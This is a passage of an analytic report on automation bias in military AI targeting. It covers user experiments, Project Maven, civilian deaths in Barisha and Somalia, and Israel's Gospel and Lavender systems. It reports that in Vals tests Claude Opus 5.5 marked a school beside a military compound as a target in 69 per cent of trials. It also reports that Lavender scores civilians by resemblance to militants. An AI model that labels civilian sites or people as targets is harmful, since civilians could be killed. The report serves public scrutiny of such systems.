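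The evidence is thinner for military targeting. Rovira's experiment used a command task, which supports applying the findings on wrong recommendations to military decisions. Patriot crews followed wrong classifications in 2003, but nobody can test what they would have done without the software. None of the experiments described here involved intelligence analysts checking real target nominations.

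Analysts probably check less when software has already given an answer. This is therefore an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because the same behaviour appears in flying, process control and prescribing. It is a bigger step to assume that analysts would override their own judgement as often as the pathologists did, or that a second analyst would help as little as a co-pilot who was also doing arithmetic. The claim that a language model's prose makes analysts less careful is the most speculative.

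Two features of targeting could make analysts behave differently from people in a simulator. Skitka's students knew their gauges were always right, so they had a clear reason to overrule the monitor. An analyst who compares the software's label with a blurred image and an informant's report may have no clearly better source. Analysts also get much poorer feedback. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine finds out almost at once, but an analyst who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out and so go on believing the software has not made a mistake.

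## Target identification experiments with the public and with cadets

Several recent experiments resemble targeting more closely than studies with cockpit gauges do. People decided whether something was an enemy target, received advice that they thought came from an AI, and could then change their minds. The results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers counted differently. In one simulation, members of the public reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them at random. In another, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in fewer than one round in 25.

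### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Four were in Europe (Britain, France, Sweden and Russia), four were in Asia and the Pacific (China, Japan, South Korea and Australia), and the ninth was the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers. Everyone went through the same steps:

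1. The participant learns to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They practise on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback.
3. Ten test rounds follow, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. Something hides part of the aircraft, and in the five harder rounds it can cover one of the three features completely.
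4. The participant answers "friendly" or "enemy".
5. Advice then arrives from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which has either had "extensive testing and training" or is still in testing.
6. The participant keeps or changes the first answer. In about one round in nine no advice comes, and the first answer stands.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right, so about half of it was wrong. An aid described as well tested was no more accurate than one described as untested, but participants saw only the descriptions.

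People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. When the description mentioned extensive testing, they switched most often for a human analyst, but when it said testing was still going on, they switched more often for the AI.

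Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They measured people's familiarity with AI (how much they had heard or read about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, and using applications they recognised as AI). They estimated how often people with different scores would switch answers after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
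|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and the best informed know when to question it.

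The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A switch counted whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. There were also very few people at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The paper's appendix has better evidence, from people who had done badly in practice. Among those who knew least about AI, about half of the switches prompted by AI advice corrected wrong answers, and the other half turned right answers into wrong ones. Among those who knew most, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. Someone who guessed and then switched blindly would be right about half the time, so the better-informed people seem to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

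Most participants also found the task very hard. In practice, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. It is reasonable for people who can't tell the aircraft apart to follow an aid that has supposedly been tested extensively. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

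### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at West Point. They invited 529 by email, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft.

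| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, pooled from both groups. The rates roughly double because leaving out the rounds with correct advice removes about half the total. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

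The higher pair of figures is more useful for targeting because it measures what people did when the software made a mistake. On either measure, cadets switched to a wrong answer less than half as often as the matched public. The model's margins of error are wide but do not overlap, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

The 8.3 per cent rate of automation bias understates how often cadets would miss a wrong nomination, because it counts only the rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer. It leaves out rounds in which a cadet had already called a friendly aircraft an enemy and the AI wrongly agreed. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. If they were equally accurate in the easier test rounds, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 23 of every 100 rounds with wrong advice and switched to one in about eight more. They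 would then have made about 31 errors and caught only about 69 per cent of the wrong nominations. This estimate is rough, because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not.

### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions helped the cadets, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their best evidence is that the cadets responded to the description of the aid, while the matched public hardly did. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the aid had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was unfinished. The corresponding rates for the public were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The paper does not explain why these rates are about half those implied by its summary tables, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the rates themselves.

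Well-calibrated users should rely more on a tested system than on an untested one. But this helps only if the system's description is true, and in this experiment the description was useless. A headquarters that trusted a manufacturer's claims about testing could make the same mistake.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the matched public. The cadets were at an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country. The two surveys were three years apart, and people became much more used to AI tools in that time. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of seeing a wing tip but less convincing for deciding whether to believe an AI.

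Skill may matter more than any of these. The matched public got 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and a cadet who can see that the tail is friendly needs advice less. The model adjusts for practice scores, but these come from only five pictures and so measure skill crudely.

It also adjusts for knowledge of AI, which made no detectable difference to automation bias, and the gap between cadets and the public remained. If training explains the gap, it probably did not do so mainly by teaching the kind of AI knowledge the survey measured. General military teaching could be responsible, or the academy may admit people who take such tests more seriously. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing cadets before and after a course, or by assigning some to take it later.

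Cadets also switched less than the matched public overall, in 14 per cent of rounds with advice compared with 23 per cent, so they may simply have been less willing to take any advice. To know whether they judged the advice well, we need to know how often they accepted it when it was right.

### The 44 per cent who seemed to reject right advice

On algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds respectively, and much more often than they followed wrong advice. The paper describes this analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

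The totals don't fit that description. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, making 1,180, and AI advice came in 44 per cent of rounds overall. That gives about 519 rounds with advice, close to the reported 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the reported 1,592. If the researchers had counted only contradictions, the totals should be about half as large. The counts therefore probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, but the researchers don't explain in the paper or its appendix how they reached the totals.

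If the inference is right, most of the "aversion" came from cadets who already agreed with the AI. The researchers defined following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI give the same answer, and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice.

About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice. Taken literally, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected 89 per cent of it. But if 77 per cent of their first answers were right, the cadet and the AI agreed from the start in about 199 of those 229 cases. That leaves about 30 real rejections in 59 disagreements, or roughly half. The same calculation for the public gives about 80 per cent. Both estimates would change considerably if people were more or less accurate than they were in practice, so they cannot replace the published figures. But they show that two nearly identical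 percentages could hide a large difference between the groups, perhaps in the cadets' favour.

The count of automation bias does not have this problem, because people can switch to match the AI only if they first disagreed with it. The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did is therefore more reliable than the finding that the two groups were equally averse to right advice.

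Even a participant who does reject the AI's advice may be confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of machines, as the researchers acknowledge. Comparing AI advice with the same advice from a human analyst is a better test for dislike of algorithms, and the experiments found none. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, while the public switched in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent.

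### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

An Israeli study made that comparison for decisions about strikes and found the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) covers two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed.

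This study is the most direct evidence here that military personnel are more suspicious of software than of people. Its sample was much larger than the one at West Point, and its participants made decisions about strikes instead of sorting pictures of aircraft. Shereshevsky adds that it is a single study with clear limitations.

He also reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. Here, that means people did not favour software over human officers, which does not show that they would catch the software's mistakes. If reviewers approved 70 out of 100 wrong nominations from human officers and 60 out of 100 from software, they would show an aversion to the software and still approve most of its errors.

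It is also unclear whether the extra information improved decisions. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduce aversion and promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. But approving more strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are lawful and hit the right targets. Earlier research found that an explanation could raise trust in an aid that performed badly.

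### A missile decision from memory

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got a very different result with members of the public. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each image as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

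The robot agreed half the time, at random. Its introduction included a warning that it could be wrong.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Following the robot reduced accuracy so much because the participants' first answers were usually right. If someone's first answer is right 72 per cent of the time, a robot that disagrees at random will be right in only 28 per cent of the disagreements.

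Participants underrated their own memory and overrated the robot. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The researchers gave no feedback that could have corrected either mistake, and targeting analysts often lack such feedback too.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed, and 65 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. This result is relevant to targeting software, which usually has no face or voice. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game.

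Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, so their 58 and 67 per cent are not directly comparable with the 3.9 per cent from West Point. When only disagreements with an aid are counted, the public in the nine-country survey deferred to the aid nearly half the time, and the cadets a little over a quarter of the time. These rates are still lower than Holbrook's, probably partly because participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image shown for less than a second.

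Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American cadets who had three months of command exercises to get to know their adviser, either a robot or a human. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. All but two of those 30 changed again after the adviser recommended protecting civilians.

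The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes are neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. Because every cadet received advice, there was no comparison group to show whether some may have changed their minds only because they were asked twice. Still, the cadets' familiarity with the robot did not make them immune to its advice, which seems to have influenced them about as much as a human's did.

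### What officers say about trust

Cadets have never had to approve a real strike. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from officers like them. Each officer rated their trust in AI in nine invented wartime scenarios. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy and the number of civilian casualties, to estimate how much each affected trust.

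Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 when the AI had the highest precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. International regulation also raised their trust. Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers distinguish between uses of AI when they have time to think about them, but not whether the same officers would notice that a program had mislabelled a water tanker as a fuel lorry.

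Stated trust may also be a poor guide to what officers authorise. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming people with machines in a war against a near-equal power. But Lushenko (2023) had warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve such technology without trusting it. An officer might doubt a system and still use it because a commander has ordered it or there is no other way to keep up.

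### What a short game leaves out

The West Point survey had ten rounds and took a median of 12 minutes, whereas an analyst may review nominations for an entire shift. A cadet who checks the wing tips carefully in the fifth round might not do so in the five-hundredth. The survey was too short to measure how fatigue or a growing queue would affect the error rate, but both would probably make people check less.

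The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was also wrong about half the time. A military force would be unlikely to keep software that bad, and people tend to check less after a long run of correct advice. The cadets' low rate of automation bias may therefore not hold for a system that is usually right.

Participants in both tests had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. In targeting, the software's nomination often comes first, so the analyst begins with a building already labelled as a weapons store. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think before they see a recommendation could reduce overtrust. If they are right, experiments that include this step will understate reliance in headquarters where analysts see the recommendation first.

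No participant in these games had a commander waiting for an answer. According to Defense One (2026), one of the West Point hypotheses was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more likely to trust faulty advice. The experiment could not test this because it compared cadets with civilians and put neither group under battle pressure. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation's procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who followed such procedures would approve wrong targets even without a personal bias towards machines.

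Other features of the games could exaggerate how much analysts would rely on a machine's advice. Participants had to choose between two answers, while an analyst may be able to ask for another image, consult a colleague or leave a case unresolved. Analysts also have far more practice than participants who had just seen five pictures, and participants with better practice scores generally switched their answers less. Participants may also accept advice that they would question before a real strike, because a mistake in a game kills nobody.

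The aircraft test could not measure errors of omission at all, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Reliance could be lower than in these games among experienced analysts who have time to investigate and permission to say no. It is more likely to be higher in a headquarters with a long queue, usually accurate software and a commander who wants targets quickly. Testing this would require an experiment that lasted at least a full shift and recreated those conditions, with only a few wrong nominations among many right ones.

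## Project Maven and the automation of image analysis

In April 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, created a Pentagon team to bring machine learning into military operations, which became known as Project Maven. According to AI Directory's summary of a 2026 history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, the team began with computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in pictures, because much of the drone footage from the wars after 2001 had gone unanalysed.

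Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, had been an intelligence officer in Afghanistan. He had struggled there to keep track of the roadside bombs that were killing American troops, because he had only paper records and programs he thought unfit for a modern war, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. He wanted intelligence to go straight to the people running operations.

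Pentagon officials at first presented Maven as an intelligence tool, separate from targeting. But Manson found that its founders had always meant to speed up the whole process from finding a target to attacking it, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the software developed, describes how funds and effort shifted from intelligence analysis to the artillery of the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice.

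Google worked on the early algorithms and a map display. Its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, whose display became the Maven Smart System.

### From a picture to a nomination

A detection algorithm learns from labelled examples, perhaps 10,000 images. It then scores how closely each part of a new image resembles those examples and draws a box around any part that scores above a set threshold. A box might be labelled "truck, 0.82". That score is not necessarily the probability that the object is a truck, and it does not show who is driving.

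The early software handled video poorly because it examined each frame as a separate still. A box could appear around a lorry and vanish a fraction of a second later. The software also marked almost everything in view. Analysts in Somalia, one of the first places to receive it, found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software, Manson told Hendrix. The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the display. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Some sceptics changed their minds when the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

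The threshold determines how much reviewers have to check. Suppose an area contains 50 military lorries and 5,000 civilian ones. With a low threshold, the software might mark 45 of the military lorries and 250 of the civilian ones, so an analyst has 295 boxes to check and about 85 per cent of them are wrong. A higher threshold might mark 30 military lorries and 50 civilian ones. The analyst then has only 80 boxes to check, but will miss 20 military lorries by looking only at the boxes.

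The Maven Smart System puts detections on a map with material from other sources, such as radar, satellites and written reports, which engineers call fusion. Fusion could show an analyst that a lorry in a drone video is standing where a satellite photographed a rocket launcher the day before. But two reports that repeat one informant's claim are only one piece of evidence, even if they appear as two marks on the map.

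In Probasco's account, Maven highlights images for an analyst to review, then sends the analyst's findings to the people who choose targets. They ask for approval up the chain of command, and the order then goes to a unit that can fire. Afterwards, analysts use Maven to record the damage. The Department of Defense reported that in one exercise, soldiers received targeting data through Maven while loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft.

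When Manson studied Project Maven in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a person had been involved. She told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of them, and that at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's performance comes from a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 staff to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Many people consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history.

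The saving would be impressive even if it were far smaller than reported. But the study does not define the performance that the two cells shared, and it gives no error rate for either. Its evidence comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the project, and from one development exercise that the researchers watched in June 2023. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, whereas the exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, where there was no risk that civilians had recently moved in. The figure of 20 also seems to leave out some of the help the corps had, since at least 21 companies worked on the software and their engineers sat with the soldiers during exercises.

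Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, which an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would have to share. Some steps are already that fast. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the corps could pass on a target in under a minute. That speed is useful for transmitting a target that someone has already checked, but it would be alarming if the minute included the check.

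Probasco also found that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had fallen. When a change in the weather made one algorithm worse, soldiers saw the problem and worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers did not defer to the software unconditionally. However, a general decline is easier to notice than one wrong label among hundreds of right ones, which is the kind of error that puts a particular building in danger.

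### Accuracy in good and bad conditions

Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and less than 30 per cent for Maven in snow. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that her book gives worse results for the first generation of models, which detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent.

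These figures describe old software and are a poor guide to what the military uses now. They also leave out how often the software mistakes other objects for targets. Of two systems that each recognise 60 per cent of tanks, one might mistake one tractor in a thousand for a tank and the other one in ten. The second would be far more dangerous in farming country.

Comparing a person and a machine by accuracy alone can mislead. Software that is right 60 per cent of the time may find more tanks in total than a soldier who is right 84 per cent of the time, because it can search every picture while the soldier can study only so many in a day. It may also make many more mistakes, so whether it is an improvement depends on who checks the results.

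### Claude and the search through text

Computer vision can find a lorry in an image but can't interpret intercepted messages about it. Maven's developers were translating and analysing captured documents early on, and later added large language models, which can summarise and search text. By 2026 the system included Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Manson reported that US forces used both computer vision and Claude in the war with Iran, in which they hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it was using AI tools but didn't name Maven. Manson told Hendrix that the command said the tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

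An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster. The official said the United States could now identify and hit 5,000 targets a day, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If each nominated target took 40 minutes to review, 5,000 would take 3,333 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 417 analysts. The official's claim is about capacity, and the published accounts of it do not include the number of people who would check the targets.

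Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon because the company wanted to bar its models from fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. By November 2026 it had no current Pentagon contract, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI did, according to 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*. Changing suppliers would not necessarily change how analysts use a model's answers. Manson pointed out that nobody outside the classified networks can see everything the military does with a company's model.

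The same Ukrainian article describes tests by Vals, an AI evaluation company. Vals asked commercial models to mark targets in drone and satellite pictures, including images of the school in Minab, which stood beside a military compound. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of the ordinary trials. The result shows that a capable general model can make a very serious mistake about a building beside a military site. It is not an error rate for Maven, because Maven has specialised algorithms for imagery and Vals did not test the versions that companies supply to armed forces.

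### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, near the Syrian village of Barisha. A 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was about 300 metres away, on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

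Manson's book revealed Maven's part in this, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) combined that finding with what Barakat had told the American broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which is stronger than the published facts support. The software seems to have correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Maven labelled it as hostile. A person made that judgement during a raid, probably with very little time. We can't tell whether the commander trusted the detection too much or would have attacked any vehicle that came so close, however it was spotted.

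The software gave the commander another decision to make. If Maven had missed the vehicle, the men might have driven home, or a helicopter crew might have noticed them a minute later. Better detection does not close the gap between seeing a vehicle and knowing who is in it, and a similar gap existed in Uruzgan.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, which the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept jointly published in November 2026, also looked beyond the single case of Barisha for a pattern in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces. Manson told Hendrix that the project chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not "ruffle so many feathers". Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating the software, described the country to her as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

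Airwars collects reports, including those from local people, of each strike and the civilians it harmed. The investigation compared Airwars's records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, and the deaths per 100 strikes and the last column are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
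| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so greater harm per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. That smaller part could be due to chance, because one strike in seven is only about nine of the original 64, and a proportion based on so few cases could easily differ by this much between two periods even if nothing had changed.

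The rules for US strikes in Somalia changed before the strikes increased, although Maven might still have caused the increase, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that this weakened the protection of civilians and that strikes then increased sharply. Under the earlier rules, US forces could attack suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab only if they threatened the United States. The new directive let them attack anyone they judged to be a member and required less coordination between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The investigation acknowledges the change in rules and adds that lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes and that the military relied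 more on contractors.

General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, told reporters in April 2017 that he would keep the old requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians (Informed Comment, 2018). If he did, looser rules are a weaker explanation for the greater harm per strike, though they could still explain why there were more strikes.

The pace of US strikes in Somalia rose before Maven arrived and then changed little in 2018. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the previous five years together. That is a rate of about 45 a year, and almost all of those strikes came before Maven. In 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, Amnesty counted 47. The pace rose much further in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. The software may have been working better by then, but many other things about the campaign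 could also have changed. Analysts had also stopped using the first algorithms soon after receiving them, so they may have used very little AI for part of the period after Maven arrived.

The counts for the two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of only 91 for almost 19 years, counting strikes that the United States declared or that were likely to be American. The comparison therefore probably includes strikes with weaker attribution. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the organization collecting reports changed in the middle of the "after" period.

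Official counts of civilian deaths are so low that they don't help much. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139 for the same period, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

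Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not claim to have shown that it caused the deaths. The Somalia data support his conclusion, though they can't rule out a benefit, because looser rules could have hidden one. Palantir told the investigators that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Testing that claim would require comparing strikes under the same rules, in the same area, with and without the software.

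### Whether analysts gain any time

The argument for automation is that watching an empty road is a poor use of a trained analyst. Software doesn't get bored, and it can detect a person in the bushes that analysts have missed. If software watches the road, the analyst can spend the day finding out who owns a lorry or who else uses a depot. The worry is that faster detection also produces more target nominations, each of which needs the same slow check as before. The backlog would then shift from unwatched video to nominations that nobody has properly verified.

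The same software could have either effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Analysts spend 200 hours watching a week's video and find ten possible targets, which take 40 minutes each to verify, for a total of about 207 hours. Software then takes over the search and finds 100 possible targets. Verifying them all takes about 67 hours, so the headquarters can fully check ten times as many targets and still save two-thirds of its analysts' time. But if it cuts the analysts' hours by nine-tenths because the software is so efficient, they have only about 12 minutes to check each target.

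The important question is how commanders use the hours they save. So far, officials and officers have announced goals for speed, volume and smaller staffs: 1,000 decisions an hour, 5,000 targets a day, and 20 people in place of 2,000. These goals do not show that anyone now spends longer on difficult cases, although some headquarters may do so without publicizing it.

Manson told Hendrix that the military would need to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. If automation frees people for harder judgements, both figures should hold steady or rise as nominations increase. If the backlog has instead moved to the people reviewing nominations, both should fall, especially on the busiest days. Rejections might fall too, but that alone would prove little, since better software would also give reviewers fewer bad nominations to reject.

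To determine whether reviewers are approving nominations carelessly or the software is accurate, the military would need some nominations it knew were wrong. The 18th Airborne Corps could add clinics and school buses to the practice targets in its exercises, then compare how often reviewers catch them on a quiet day and when the queue is long. For real operations, much of the information may already exist. People told Manson that these systems tag every piece of data so it can be traced later. If so, the Pentagon could calculate the average review time for a campaign and publish it without revealing any targets.

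## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Manson argued that the Pentagon would need to disclose how long its staff spend on each target. Israeli intelligence officers have anonymously given reporters such figures, and the military disputes their account. The best-known figure comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language news site Local Call. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, and had checked only that the person was a man.

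### What the two systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes objects to attack, such as buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that the software was built on hundreds of algorithms and let soldiers search a huge store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide signs of digging where it had buried a rocket. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of places and people that forces can attack later.

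According to +972 Magazine, Lavender rates almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers gave it data on known members, and it looks for people with similar records. The Post's sources said that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address or phone number. Staff then choose a threshold and treat people who score above it as possible targets.

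A high score therefore means someone's records resemble those of people already on a list. Civilians fleeing bombardment also change address, and one officer told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. If so, the software learned to flag people who communicate like rescue workers.

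A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have gone home. Sylvia (2025) describes another program, Fire Factory, which Israel first used in combat in 2021 to plan airstrikes quickly. Lavender's mistakes can therefore pass through several programs before an airstrike.

### How many targets the software added

RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that the military had been running short of targets, so it set up a targeting directorate to build a bank of them before a war. Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff until early 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that "once the machine was activated" it generated 100 a day. Over a full year, that would be a 730-fold increase. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports a smaller claim he made in December 2022,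 that the military identified as many targets in a month as it once did in a year. That is a twelvefold increase. He may have been counting different things, such as a wartime peak and a peacetime average. Neither claim gives the share of the new targets that were valid.

After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the military said it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. At 100 a day, Gospel would have supplied only 3,500 of them. Either it was producing far more by then, or most of the targets came from elsewhere. The Post reported that the military began with a database compiled over years and turned to Gospel when those targets ran low, which partly supports the second explanation. However, in a press release of 2 November 2023, the military said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That could mean that the software first proposed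 a building, or only that it added a detail to an existing file.

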